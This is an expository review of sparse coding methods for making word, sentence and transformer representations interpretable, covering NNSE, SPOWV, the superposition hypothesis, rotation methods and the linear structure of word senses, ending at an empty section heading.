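# Sparse coding for interpretable features in word, sentence and transformer representations

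## Dense language vectors and sparse codes

Computer models of language turn each word, sentence or passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Individually, those numbers usually mean nothing to a reader. Sparse coding rewrites a vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary learned from data. Researchers hope that each entry will stand for something recognizable, such as fruit or legal vocabulary, so that a reader can see which properties of a text the vector holds. Neuroscientists and engineers developed the method for images and other signals in the 1990s, and researchers have also applied it to language since 2012.

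### Kinds of language vector

The oldest kind of word vector starts from counts. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, took a vocabulary of 40,000 English words and counted how often each word occurred in each of 10 million web documents. In 16 billion words of web text they also counted grammatical contexts, such as "coach" as the object of "fires". Raw counts mostly reflect how common a word is, so they replaced each count with its positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI). For a word w and a context f this is

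PPMI(w, f) = max(0, log [ p(w, f) / (p(w) p(f)) ]),

where p(w, f) is the share of all counts that fall on the pair. Suppose the word accounts for one count in 10,000 and the context for one in 1,000. Chance alone would then put one count in 10 million on the pair. If the pair in fact receives eight in 10 million, its PPMI is log 8, or about 2.1. Pairs rarer than chance get zero.

The resulting table has a row for each word and a column for each context, and most of its entries are zero. Contexts that mean nearly the same thing also have separate, unrelated columns. Singular value decomposition (SVD) deals with both problems by finding the directions along which the rows vary most and keeping only the first few hundred. Each word then has a dense vector, one in which nearly every coordinate is non-zero.

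Two later methods learn dense vectors without this separate compression step. The skip-gram method in the word2vec software trains a small network to predict a word's neighbours from the word. GloVe fits vectors whose products match the logarithms of co-occurrence counts. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) uses 300-coordinate vectors of both types.

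All of these methods give a word one vector wherever it occurs, so "bank" has the same vector beside a river as on a high street. A sentence embedding is instead a single vector for a whole sentence. A transformer, the kind of network behind current chatbots, computes a fresh vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. These vectors are its activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the main sequence of them, the residual stream, as a running sum:

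activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ − 1 + attention output + MLP output.

Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. To study how a transformer represents "bank" in one sentence, a researcher therefore has to choose a layer, a token, and whether to read the running sum or the output of one of the components that add to it.

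### Why single coordinates are hard to read

In one of Murphy and colleagues' SVD models, the nearest neighbours of "pear" are mango, plum, cranberry, blueberry and melon, which are very good matches. But the coordinate on which "pear" has its largest weight is hard to interpret. Its most positive words are "action, records, government, record, search", and its most negative are "sound, need, s, species, award". Other coordinates are no clearer. The top words of one, picked at random from a 300-coordinate model, are "plan, engine, e, rock, very". Every word in that model has a non-zero value on all 300 coordinates.

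Word vectors can place similar words close together even when their individual coordinates mean nothing, because similarity depends on the angle between two vectors. Rotating the whole space changes the coordinates but preserves every angle. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) extends this point to networks that take word vectors as input. If any invertible linear transformation is applied to the vectors, and its inverse to the weights that multiply them, the network behaves exactly as before. The paper describes such a space as having no privileged basis, since nothing in the computation singles out the axes. The residual stream of a transformer is also such a space. SVD does produce specific axes, but it chooses them by how much variation they capture across the whole vocabulary, which gives no reason to expect any one axis to represent a concept such as fruit.

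Coordinates can also look interpretable when they are not. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on sentence embeddings from BERT, an early transformer. People looked for a common pattern in the sentences with the highest values on each coordinate. They found one for 80% of the coordinates, but also for 82% of randomly chosen directions. For random sets of sentences, the figure was 14%. People confidently gave one coordinate three incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of text. The samples were small (25 coordinates and 33 random directions), but the experiment gives no sign that coordinates are more interpretable than random directions.

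In the hidden layer of an MLP, by contrast, the network applies a non-linear function to each coordinate separately, so the axes matter to the computation, and it is reasonable to ask what a single unit, or neuron, responds to. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and for years this was the standard reason to look for features other than single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, have since found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, the networks now used for most sparse coding of transformers. The case against using single coordinates as features is therefore much stronger for word vectors and the residual stream than for MLP neurons.

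### The sparse coding objective

Let x be a dense vector with L coordinates. The dictionary D is a table with L rows and K columns, and each column is an atom, a direction in the same space as x. The sparse code a is a list of K weights, one for each atom, and this report's word for a single position in that list is a latent. The product Da is the sum of the atoms, each multiplied by its weight. Sparse coding chooses one dictionary for the whole collection of vectors, and a code for each vector, so as to minimise the total of

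‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁.

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The L1 norm, ‖a‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on that sum. When λ is zero, the objective includes only the reconstruction error. As λ rises, more weights fall to exactly zero and the reconstruction gets worse.

Ideally, training would minimize L0, the number of non-zero weights. But shrinking a weight from 0.5 to 0.4 doesn't change L0, so, as Barez and colleagues explain, its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't minimize it directly. Training uses the L1 penalty instead, because it falls steadily as a weight shrinks. Researchers still report L0, usually averaged over many inputs, as a measure of how sparse the resulting code is.

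They report the quality of the reconstruction as explained variance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̂ is the reconstruction Da and x̄ is the mean of all the vectors. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction. A score of 0 is no better than answering with the mean every time. L0 and explained variance belong together, since almost any method can improve one by giving up some of the other.

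The dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than the vectors have coordinates (K > L). The atoms then cannot all be orthogonal, and a vector generally has infinitely many exact reconstructions, so the penalty is needed to select among them. Faruqui and colleagues turned their 300-coordinate vectors into codes with 3,000 latents, of which more than 90% were zero for a typical word.

This form of the problem comes from research on vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) asked whether the statistics of natural images could explain how cells in the visual cortex respond. The atoms their method learned from images were small oriented patches that closely resembled the response patterns of simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals. Olshausen and Field (1997) then addressed the overcomplete case in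 *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. Researchers came to trust the method largely because its atoms agreed with independent biological measurements. Research on language has had no equally direct reference against which to check learned atoms.

In *Non-negative sparse coding* (2002), Hoyer added the requirement that weights be non-negative. Negative weights let one atom cancel part of another, which conflicts with the idea of building a whole from parts. Hoyer also required the data and atoms to be non-negative. Murphy and colleagues, who brought the method to word vectors, kept the restriction on the weights but dropped it for the atoms.

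For a fixed dictionary, finding the best code is a convex problem, so a search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Finding the dictionary and the codes together is not convex, so Hoyer's algorithm, which alternately improves the codes and the dictionary while holding the other fixed, may not find the best dictionary.

### A worked example

Suppose a dictionary for two-dimensional vectors has three atoms of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). Here are three of the ways to encode the vector (1.6, 1.2) exactly.

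| Weight on (1, 0) | Weight on (0, 1) | Weight on (0.8, 0.6) | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |

The squared error is zero in every row, so only the penalty determines which row is best. Each unit of weight on the diagonal atom adds 1 to the penalty and reduces the other two weights by a total of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so using the diagonal atom alone gives the exact answer with the lowest penalty.

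Minimizing the full objective, however, gives the right atom too small a weight, because the L1 penalty shrinks it. With the diagonal atom alone at weight t, the objective is (2 − t)² + λt, which is smallest at t = 2 − λ/2. For λ = 0.1, the weight is 1.95 instead of 2. At λ = 4, the weight reaches zero and the code is empty.

The example also shows why atoms need a fixed length. Suppose the dictionary held (10, 0) and (0, 10) in place of the first two atoms. Their weights would be 0.16 and 0.12, with an L1 norm of 0.28, so the penalty would now favour two atoms over one. Hoyer points out that, without a limit on length, training can always lower the objective by stretching the atoms and shrinking the weights, until the penalty has no effect. The usual remedy is to fix every atom's length at 1 or cap it at 1.

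Hoyer ran an experiment with the same structure on 3 × 3 pixel images built from ten known patterns: six single bars (three rows and three columns) and four double bars, each made of two neighbouring single bars. Sparse coding with ten atoms recovered all ten patterns. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which has no sparsity penalty, found the six single bars when it had six atoms. These already reconstruct every image perfectly, so adding double bars could not improve the fit, and with ten atoms the method did not recover all the single bars correctly. Sparse coding learns the double bars because they lower its penalty. With all patterns at unit length, the penalty for a double bar is 1 if it has its own atom and about 1.41 if it is a sum of two single bars.

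In that experiment, double bars were among the patterns that generated the data. If the images had contained only single bars that often appeared in neighbouring pairs, the penalty would still have favoured an atom for the pair. Likewise, the lower penalty for the diagonal atom above is not evidence that (1.6, 1.2) arose from one property rather than two that happened to occur together.

### Why the codes might be readable

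The objective has no term for meaning, but researchers have offered two main hypotheses for why the atoms should be meaningful anyway, one from psychology and one from the study of neural networks.

Murphy and colleagues make a psychological argument for sparse codes. When experimenters ask people to list the properties of a concrete thing, the combined answers typically come to about 10 to 20 properties, and different kinds of thing share few of them. Animals have limbs, insects have antennae, and electronic devices have screens. People also store positive facts about a thing and not the endless negative ones, such as that dogs have no wheels. Murphy and colleagues conclude that a plausible representation of word meaning should hold only positive facts, draw on a wide range of property types, and use only a few of them for each word. A non-negative sparse code with a large dictionary fits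 this description.

The argument gives a good reason to prefer sparse codes as a model of human concepts, but it is weaker as a prediction about vectors derived from text. The lists contain what people mention when asked, mostly about concrete nouns. It is not obvious that a few features would also be enough to describe "although" or "justice", or that co-occurrence counts would separate into the same features.

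The superposition hypothesis holds that a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being in French. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Reading off one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This interference is rare if each feature is rarely active.

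Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p. h is positive when only the first feature is active and negative when only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are active and cancel, which happens with probability p². A decoder that keeps the positive and negative parts separately recovers each feature with an explained variance of 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.95 for p = 0.05. A linear decoder cannot exceed 0.5, however rare the features are.

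Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions. They trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

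If large language models do the same, an activation is a sum of a few directions from a set larger than the number of coordinates. Recovering those directions is the problem that sparse coding addresses. Shi and colleagues cite results from compressed sensing showing that sparse optimisation can recover k active features out of d when the number of dimensions is of the order of k log(d/k), provided the directions are suitably spread out. A single linear readout that works for every combination needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly with the square of k. These guarantees assume that the directions are already known, but for a language model the dictionary also has to be learned from the activations.

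It is unsettled whether large models also use superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" how far their results carry over to real networks, and four years later Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to unrelated things are weak evidence for it, because they also appear without superposition when features are orthogonal to one another but not aligned with the neuron axes. Success with sparse coding is also inconclusive, since dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. Direct evidence would be a layer with more recoverable features than dimensions, but Shi and colleagues report no such count for any trained network in their survey. The hypothesis also assumes that features are directions, and some probably are not, since researchers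 have found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles.

Even if superposition is real, the features may not be ones a person would recognise. Elhage and colleagues avoid defining a feature as something humans understand, because a network such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that nobody has yet described. A dictionary could match such a network's features exactly and still contain atoms that nobody can name.

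## Factorising word vectors into sparse codes

Murphy and colleagues called their 2012 method Non-Negative Sparse Embedding (NNSE). The 2015 method of Faruqui and colleagues is usually known as SPOWV, for sparse overcomplete word vectors. Both take a table of dense word vectors and solve a version of the sparse coding objective. NNSE's codes are shorter than its input vectors, while SPOWV's are 10 or 20 times longer than its input vectors.

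### Non-Negative Sparse Embedding

Murphy and colleagues compressed the raw co-occurrence counts first because factorising them directly would have taken far more computation. They ran SVD separately on the grammatical contexts and on the documents, kept 1,000 dimensions of each, and joined the results into a table of 35,560 words by 2,000 dimensions. NNSE then minimises the sparse coding objective, ‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁, summed over all the words, with no negative weights and no atom longer than 1. They set λ to 0.05 throughout and tried dictionaries of 50, 300 and 1,000 atoms. None of these is overcomplete, since each has fewer atoms than the 2,000 input dimensions.

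To solve the problem they used an algorithm from Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*. It works through the data one vector at a time, or in small batches, and repeats three steps:

1. Hold the dictionary fixed and find the best code a for the current vector x.
2. Add this code to two running totals, S = Σ aaᵀ and T = Σ xaᵀ.
3. Hold the codes fixed and update the atoms one by one. For atom dⱼ, compute u = dⱼ + (tⱼ − Dsⱼ)/Sⱼⱼ, where tⱼ and sⱼ are the j-th columns of T and S. The new atom is u, shortened to length 1 if it is longer.

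The difference tⱼ − Dsⱼ is the sum of aⱼ(x − Da) over all words so far, where x − Da is the part of the word that the reconstruction misses and aⱼ is the word's weight on atom j. Each update therefore moves an atom towards what is still missing from the reconstructions of the words that use it, and the words that use it most have the most influence. The two totals keep the same dimensions however many words are processed, so the algorithm never has to hold the whole collection in memory.

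The totals include codes computed with earlier versions of the dictionary. Mairal and colleagues prove that the procedure still converges, but only to a stationary point, where no small change to the dictionary gives a first-order improvement. They also note that no formula links λ to the number of non-zero weights, so a researcher has to choose a value for λ, run the method and count the non-zero weights.

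Murphy and colleagues report the following counts. The last column is calculated from the average number of non-zero weights per word.

| Model | Non-zero weights per word | Words per dimension | Zeros as published | Zeros implied by the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD, 300 dimensions | 300.0 | 35,560.0 | 0% | 0% |
| NNSE, 50 | 9.0 | 6,422.4 | 81.94% | 82.0% |
| NNSE, 300 | 28.8 | 3,418.5 | 90.39% | 90.4% |
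| NNSE, 1,000 | 51.1 | 1,818.2 | 99.95% | 94.9% |

The published sparsity of 99.95% must be a mistake. With 1,000 latents, it would mean an average of 0.5 non-zero weights per word, but the same table reports 51.1. The number of words per dimension also implies a sparsity of 94.9%.

As the dictionary grows, each latent covers fewer words but each word uses more latents. At 1,000 latents, the average word uses about 51, well above the 10 to 20 properties in the psychological argument for the method.

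The codes are much easier to read than SVD coordinates. The largest weight for "pear" is 0.84, on a latent whose top words include raspberry, peach and mango. Smaller weights fall on plural fruit names (0.25), trees (0.10) and two groups of prepared foods. The latents for "motorbike" cover motorcycling, leisure vehicles, car sales, accident litigation and racing. These are mostly topics in which the word comes up, and none is a property of the object, such as having two wheels. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that NNSE cannot yet model the task of listing properties.

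They compared NNSE with SVD on five tests of word meaning, such as matching human similarity ratings and sorting nouns into categories. SVD did best with about 200 to 300 dimensions, and on some tests it got worse as they added more. NNSE did far worse than SVD with few dimensions and needed at least 1,000 to perform well, but its best results were about as good as SVD's. NNSE probably needs more dimensions because each one helps to describe only some of the words, about one in 20 in the largest model, while each SVD dimension helps to describe every word.

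NNSE and SVD also reached nearly identical peak accuracy in a test on brain scans, which involved predicting the brain activity of nine people thinking about 60 everyday objects. Here SVD did not decline at larger sizes, probably because the regression used for prediction could ignore noisy dimensions. NNSE's advantage over SVD was that people found its dimensions far more coherent.

### Sparse Overcomplete Word Vectors

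SPOWV works on any existing set of word vectors, without the text used to build them. Faruqui and colleagues minimise the same sum plus τ‖D‖², a penalty on the size of the atoms that replaces NNSE's limit on their length. They chose τ = 0.00001 because it gave atoms with lengths close to 1.

The codes are fitted by gradient descent, which with an L1 penalty produces many small weights but hardly any exact zeros. The penalty pushes a weight towards zero by the same amount at every step, so the weight can keep jumping over zero. Suppose λ is 0.5, the step size is 0.1, and a weight that starts at 0.12 has no effect on the reconstruction error. The weight goes to 0.07, 0.02, −0.03, then back to 0.02, and so on. When each step uses only a sample of the data, noise in the gradient also moves weights off zero.

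The remedy, regularised dual averaging, is to recompute each weight from the whole history of its gradients. Let ḡ be the average gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to one weight over the t steps so far. The penalty is not part of ḡ. The new weight is

0 if |ḡ| ≤ λ, and otherwise −sign(ḡ) · (ηt/√G) · (|ḡ| − λ),

where η is a learning rate and G is the sum of the squared gradients. With λ = 0.5, an average gradient of −0.4 gives a weight of exactly zero. An average of −0.7 gives a positive weight in proportion to the excess, 0.2. An atom therefore enters a word's code only if it reduces the error by more, on average, than the penalty costs. For non-negative codes, the update also sets any negative result to zero.

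Faruqui and colleagues also wanted binary codes, because these resemble the yes-or-no features of traditional linguistics. Finding the best binary code directly is NP-hard, and for 100,000 words and 1,000 latents it would involve about 100 million variables, so they instead took the non-negative codes and changed every non-zero weight to 1.

The experiments applied the method to four sets of word vectors: GloVe, skip-gram, "global context" and multilingual. The global context vectors come from a network that also uses the whole document, and the multilingual vectors come from translated text. The last three columns show average scores over seven tasks.

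| Starting vectors | Coordinates | Latents | Zeros | Original | Sparse | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 | 3,000 | 91% | 76.2 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Skip-gram | 300 | 3,000 | 92% | 78.0 | 79.4 | 79.8 |
| Global context | 50 | 500 | 98% | 61.9 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Multilingual | 48 | 960 | 93% | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 |

Most entries in the codes are zero, but some codes have many non-zero entries. For a GloVe word, nine per cent of the 3,000 entries are non-zero, which is 270, nearly as many as in the original vector.

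The average gain was 4.2 points for the sparse codes and 4.8 for the binary ones, and the weaker starting vectors gained most. The binary result suggests that, for these tasks, knowing which latents are active is about as useful as knowing their weights. The exceptions were on SimLex, 999 word pairs that people have rated for similarity. The sparse codes lowered the skip-gram score there from 43.6 to 41.7 and barely changed the multilingual score (28.7 against 28.1).

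With GloVe, the average score rose steadily as the code grew from 300 to 3,000 latents, then began to fall. Two simpler methods, which kept the vectors at their original length and made them sparse or binary by thresholding each coordinate, scored below the unmodified vectors.

### Where the gains come from

Six of the seven tasks in that comparison use a logistic regression trained on the word vectors, which can only learn a linear boundary. It can learn many more such boundaries from a code with 3,000 latents than from a vector with 300 coordinates. The gains may therefore come from the extra inputs rather than from a better representation of meaning.

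*Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) supports this explanation. Templeton encoded 300-coordinate vectors with a sparse dictionary and trained logistic regressions on the original vectors, the codes and the vectors rebuilt from the codes. Accuracy at judging film reviews was 85.4% with the originals, 86.5% with the codes and 83.0% with the rebuilt vectors. Accuracy at sorting questions by type was 84.2%, 84.0% and 75.8%, in the same order. A rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of atoms, with the weights given by the code, so it can't contain information that the code lacks. The codes probably did better because they gave a linear classifier more features to use, which made up for the information lost in encoding.

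Later comparisons using several kinds of classifier also found smaller gains. In *Word2Sense* (Panigrahi, Simhadri and Bhattacharyya, 2019), SPOWV improves on word2vec by an average of 0.65 points over six tasks. In *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation* (Xia and Zhu, 2023), it gains about 1.1 points on word2vec and 1.8 on GloVe over five tasks. But it scores 7.6 points below word2vec on the task where word2vec does best relative to the other methods, which is deciding whether the first two or the last two words of a three-word noun phrase belong together.

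Sparse codes do clearly worse than the original vectors on analogies. The task is to find the word that stands to "king" as "woman" stands to "man", and the answer depends on the angles between vectors. Templeton's original vectors got 88% right, while codes with an average of 127 non-zero weights got 50% and codes with 20 got 20%. Vectors rebuilt from the 127-weight codes still scored 83%, so most of the information had survived and the problem lay in comparing the codes by angle. Vectors rebuilt from the 20-weight codes scored only 33%, so those codes had lost much of the information.

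### Imposing sparsity during training

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning*, learned sparse word vectors without a separate encoding step. They added an L1 penalty on the word vectors to the training objective of CBOW, the word2vec method that predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. They used regularised dual averaging to get exact zeros. They then trained each method below on the same Wikipedia text of about a billion words, with SPOWV starting from the CBOW vectors.

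| Method | Dimensions | Zeros | Analogies | WordSim-353 | SimLex | Rare words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 300 | 0% | 73.6 | 67.2 | 38.8 | 45.2 | 56.2 |
| Sparse CBOW | 300 | 90% | 70.1 | 68.3 | 44.5 | 42.3 | 56.3 |
| SPOWV | 300 | 88% | 28.7 | 59.9 | 30.4 | 38.8 | 39.4 |
| SPOWV | 3,000 | 96% | 67.4 | 68.2 | 39.1 | 44.8 | 54.6 |
| NNSE | 300 | 89% | 28.6 | 68.6 | 27.6 | 41.8 | 41.7 |

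Sparse CBOW matches the dense average score with about 30 non-zero weights per word, while the longer SPOWV codes use about 125 and score slightly lower. Sparse CBOW does better than CBOW on SimLex but worse on analogies and rare words, and it matches CBOW on analogies only when fewer than 85% of its weights are zero. The comparison puts NNSE at a disadvantage because it used 300 dimensions, although Murphy and colleagues had found that NNSE needs at least 1,000. Memory limits also restricted NNSE to 40,000 words, compared with about 389,000 for the other methods.

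In *Online Learning of Interpretable Word Embeddings*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2015) trained skip-gram vectors without a penalty, requiring only that coordinates not be negative. The simplest way to enforce this is to set any negative coordinate to zero after each update, but this can distort the vector if many coordinates become negative at once. Their improved version keeps reducing the learning rate for an update until fewer than one coordinate in 60 would become negative, or until the rate reaches a minimum. On 203 word pairs, the improved version scored 71.7, against 67.4 for ordinary skip-gram and 63.7 for the simple version. They don't report how many coordinates end up at zero, so it is unclear how sparse the vectors are. Their figure for NNSE comes from the 2012 paper, which used a different and much larger collection of text, so comparing the scores doesn't show which method is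 better.

Both approaches require training from scratch on the original text. The new vectors may be easier to read, but they don't help anyone understand a set of vectors already in use.

### Rotation without sparsity

Rotating the vector space of an ordinary skip-gram model doesn't change how well the model fits its data. A non-negativity constraint or an L1 penalty removes this freedom, because most rotations would make some coordinates negative or change the sum of their absolute values. Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, asked how much could be gained by choosing a good rotation alone.

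The rotation methods come from psychology, where researchers rotate questionnaire results so that each question relates mainly to one underlying trait. They minimise a quantity whose main part is the sum, for each word, of vⱼ²vₗ² over all pairs of different coordinates j and l. This sum is small when a word has a few large coordinates and many small ones. For example, the vector (1, 1) scores 2, counting the pair in both orders, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which scores zero. Because the same rotation applies to all 306,491 words in the vocabulary, it leaves most coordinates small but very few exactly zero.

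Rotating the word vectors did not change their scores on similarity and analogies as long as the new axes stayed at right angles. SPOWV codes made from the same vectors scored 59.4% on grammatical analogies, compared with 65.2% for the original vectors. Letting the axes tilt towards one another raised the SimLex score from 0.374 to 0.422 but lowered the grammatical analogy score to about 62%. Most of the rotations scored higher than both the original vectors and SPOWV on an automatic measure of coherence.

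Park and colleagues' rotation thus keeps all the information in the vectors, but a full description of a word still takes 300 numbers. The numbers can also be negative, so each axis has two ends to interpret. One axis has "depends", "depend" and "rely" at one end and "on", "upon" and "onto" at the other. A rotation also can't add axes, so if the vectors hold more than 300 features, as the superposition hypothesis would allow, some features will have to share an axis.

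### Dictionaries with ready-made labels

Another problem is that learned dictionaries can change from one training run to the next. Xia and Zhu trained SPINE, a sparse autoencoder for word vectors, twice and found an overlap of only 7% between the top five dimensions. They don't explain how they matched dimensions between the runs, so the figure is only rough evidence. They also note that when several atoms are very similar, the L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, more or less arbitrarily.

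Their solution is to describe each word as a sum of other words' vectors instead of learning a dictionary. The dictionary is then the same every time, but each code needs one latent for every word in the vocabulary. For 30,000 words, the table of codes would have 900 million entries.

Templeton used a smaller dictionary of 3,000 common words, chosen to be varied, so that every atom has a name from the start. The vector for "carbon", for example, is written as 0.79 × nitrogen + 0.30 × fossil + 0.13 × wood and so on. In early trials grammar was mixed into all the atoms, so Templeton added 11 grammatical ones, for properties such as being a noun or a plural, and removed those directions from the word atoms. The code for "carbon" has 20 non-zero weights, 11 of them grammatical.

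The names can still mislead, as the latent labelled "shall" is strongest for "henceforth", "herein" and "hereby", and seems to represent a formal, old-fashioned tone. Reconstruction is also slightly worse with real words as atoms than with a learned dictionary at the same sparsity. Templeton also warns that similar dense vectors can receive very different codes, which is a weakness of sparse coding in general.

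Other researchers learned sparse representations directly from text. In *Learning Word Representations with Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, Yogatama, Faruqui and colleagues arranged the penalty on the latents in a hierarchy and made the method fast enough for billions of words. Panigrahi and colleagues replaced sparse coding with a topic model. For each word, they treated all the words found within five places of it as one document, produced by a mixture of "senses". Each sense is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, so its most probable words describe it. They inferred 3,000 senses, merged near-duplicates to leave about 2,250, and kept only the 75 largest weights for each word.

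The resulting codes came within 0.035 of word2vec's correlation with human ratings on all nine similarity tests. Cutting them to 75 weights lowered average precision from 0.79 to 0.75 on a test of whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". Because the method starts from counts, the senses it finds describe how words are used in the text rather than the information in a given set of dense vectors.

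## Word senses as sums of shared directions

NNSE and SPOWV split word vectors into readable parts, but neither method explains why a word vector should be a sum of parts in the first place. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, offered an explanation for ambiguous words. "Tie" can mean a garment, a drawn match or the act of fastening, yet skip-gram and GloVe give it a single vector. They claim that

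v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃),

where v(tie₁) is the vector that the garment sense would have had if someone had labelled every "tie" in the text by its sense before training. The weights α are positive.

### A random-walk model of text

The argument starts from a model of how text arises, which Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, had built to explain why word vectors work. At each position in the text there is a hidden discourse vector c, which represents what the text is about at that point. The probability that the next word is w is

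exp(c · v_w) / Z_c,

where v_w is the word's vector and Z_c is the sum of exp(c · v) over the whole vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The discourse vector drifts slowly, in a random walk, so neighbouring words come from almost the same discourse.

The model assumes that word vectors point evenly in all directions. From this it follows that Z_c is nearly the same number Z for almost every discourse, which makes it possible to work out how often words occur together. With d coordinates,

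log p(w) ≈ ‖v_w‖²/2d − log Z,

log p(w, w′) ≈ ‖v_w + v_w′‖²/2d − 2 log Z.

If we subtract the first expression for each of the two words from the second, the left-hand side becomes the words' pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is PPMI without the cut-off at zero, and the right-hand side becomes v_w · v_w′/d. The model therefore gives a reason why a few hundred coordinates can reproduce a huge table of PMI values. However, Arora and colleagues warn that the error in the PMI formula can be as large as the PMI itself.

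### Why the senses add up

The 2018 version of the word-sense paper changes the model slightly. The discourse vector now has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance C, a single discourse produces a window of n words, and Z_c equals Z exp(‖c‖²). Let u_w be the average vector of the words in a window, averaged again over all the windows that contain w. By Theorem 1, a word's vector is approximately a linear function of this average context, v_w ≈ A u_w, where the matrix A is the same for every word.

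The proof compares two ways of estimating the discourse:

1. Given all n words of a window, the expected discourse is (C⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹(v₁ + … + vₙ), where I is the identity matrix.
2. Given only that w occurred, the expected discourse is (C⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹v_w.
3. Averaging the first estimate over all windows that contain w must give the second. Solving for v_w gives A = n(C⁻¹ + 2I)(C⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹.

Theorem 2 then follows because a linear map preserves weighted sums. If a fraction f of a word's occurrences have one sense and the rest have another, the word's average context is f times the first sense's average context plus (1 − f) times the second's, so v_w ≈ f v₁ + (1 − f)v₂.

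Suppose that 80% of the occurrences of "bank" are about money and 20% about rivers. In two dimensions, let the average contexts be (0.9, 0.1) for money and (0.1, 0.7) for rivers, and let A double the first coordinate and triple the second. Trained separately, the two senses would have the vectors (1.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 2.1). The average context of "bank" over all its occurrences is (0.74, 0.22), which A turns into (1.48, 0.66). This equals 0.8 × (1.8, 0.3) + 0.2 × (0.2, 2.1). The cosine between "bank" and its money sense is 0.97, but only 0.49 for its river sense, so the rarer sense is much harder to see in a list of nearest neighbours.

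The theorems depend on strong assumptions. Each window has a single discourse, and given that discourse, words are generated independently, so word order has no effect. The corpus must also be large enough for the averages to converge, and training must find the vectors that the model assumes, which real methods do only approximately.

### Testing the sum with artificial words

No large corpus has every word sense labelled, so in the 2016 version of the paper, Arora and colleagues made ambiguous words whose senses were known. They picked two random words, replaced every occurrence of either with one new word, and trained a vector for the new word while leaving all other vectors unchanged. The new vector lay very close to the plane through the two original vectors, with an average cosine of 0.97.

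The weights did not match Theorem 2, though. The more frequent word had a weight of about 1, and the rarer word's weight fell with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, roughly as 1 − 0.5 log₁₀(ratio). A word ten times rarer than its partner would therefore get about half its partner's weight, rather than the tenth expected from Theorem 2.

The 2016 paper traces the logarithm to PMI. Suppose "bank" merges two words, a common one about money and a rare one about rivers, and the river word is r times as frequent as the money word. "Bank" then occurs near "creek" as often as the river word did, but its total count is 1 + 1/r times the river word's, so its PMI with "creek" is lower by log(1 + 1/r). For r = 0.01 the drop is only 4.6, and the river word keeps a noticeable weight. If the weights followed relative frequency instead, rare senses would almost vanish and be harder to find.

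The published version merged many pairs at once and compared the new vectors with the predictions of Theorem 2. The cosine was about 0.9 when there were few pairs and still above 0.7 with 30,000. Those 30,000 pairs used 60,000 words, most of the vocabulary, so the contexts of each merged word consisted largely of other merged words. The results are good evidence for the sum but weak evidence about its weights. If two vectors have equal length and are at right angles, mixing them in the proportions 1 to 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 gives two vectors with a cosine of 0.93, so a score of 0.9 is compatible with either rule.

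Arora and colleagues also tested real ambiguous words, using WordNet, a hand-built database of English word senses. The cosine between a word's vector and the space spanned by vectors for its WordNet senses was 0.72 to 0.76. For a space spanned by five random directions in 300 dimensions, it would be about 0.13. Real words fit the claim fairly well, though less closely than the artificial ones. Some of the gap may come from WordNet, whose sense distinctions may not match those in the corpus.

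### Discourse atoms and k-SVD

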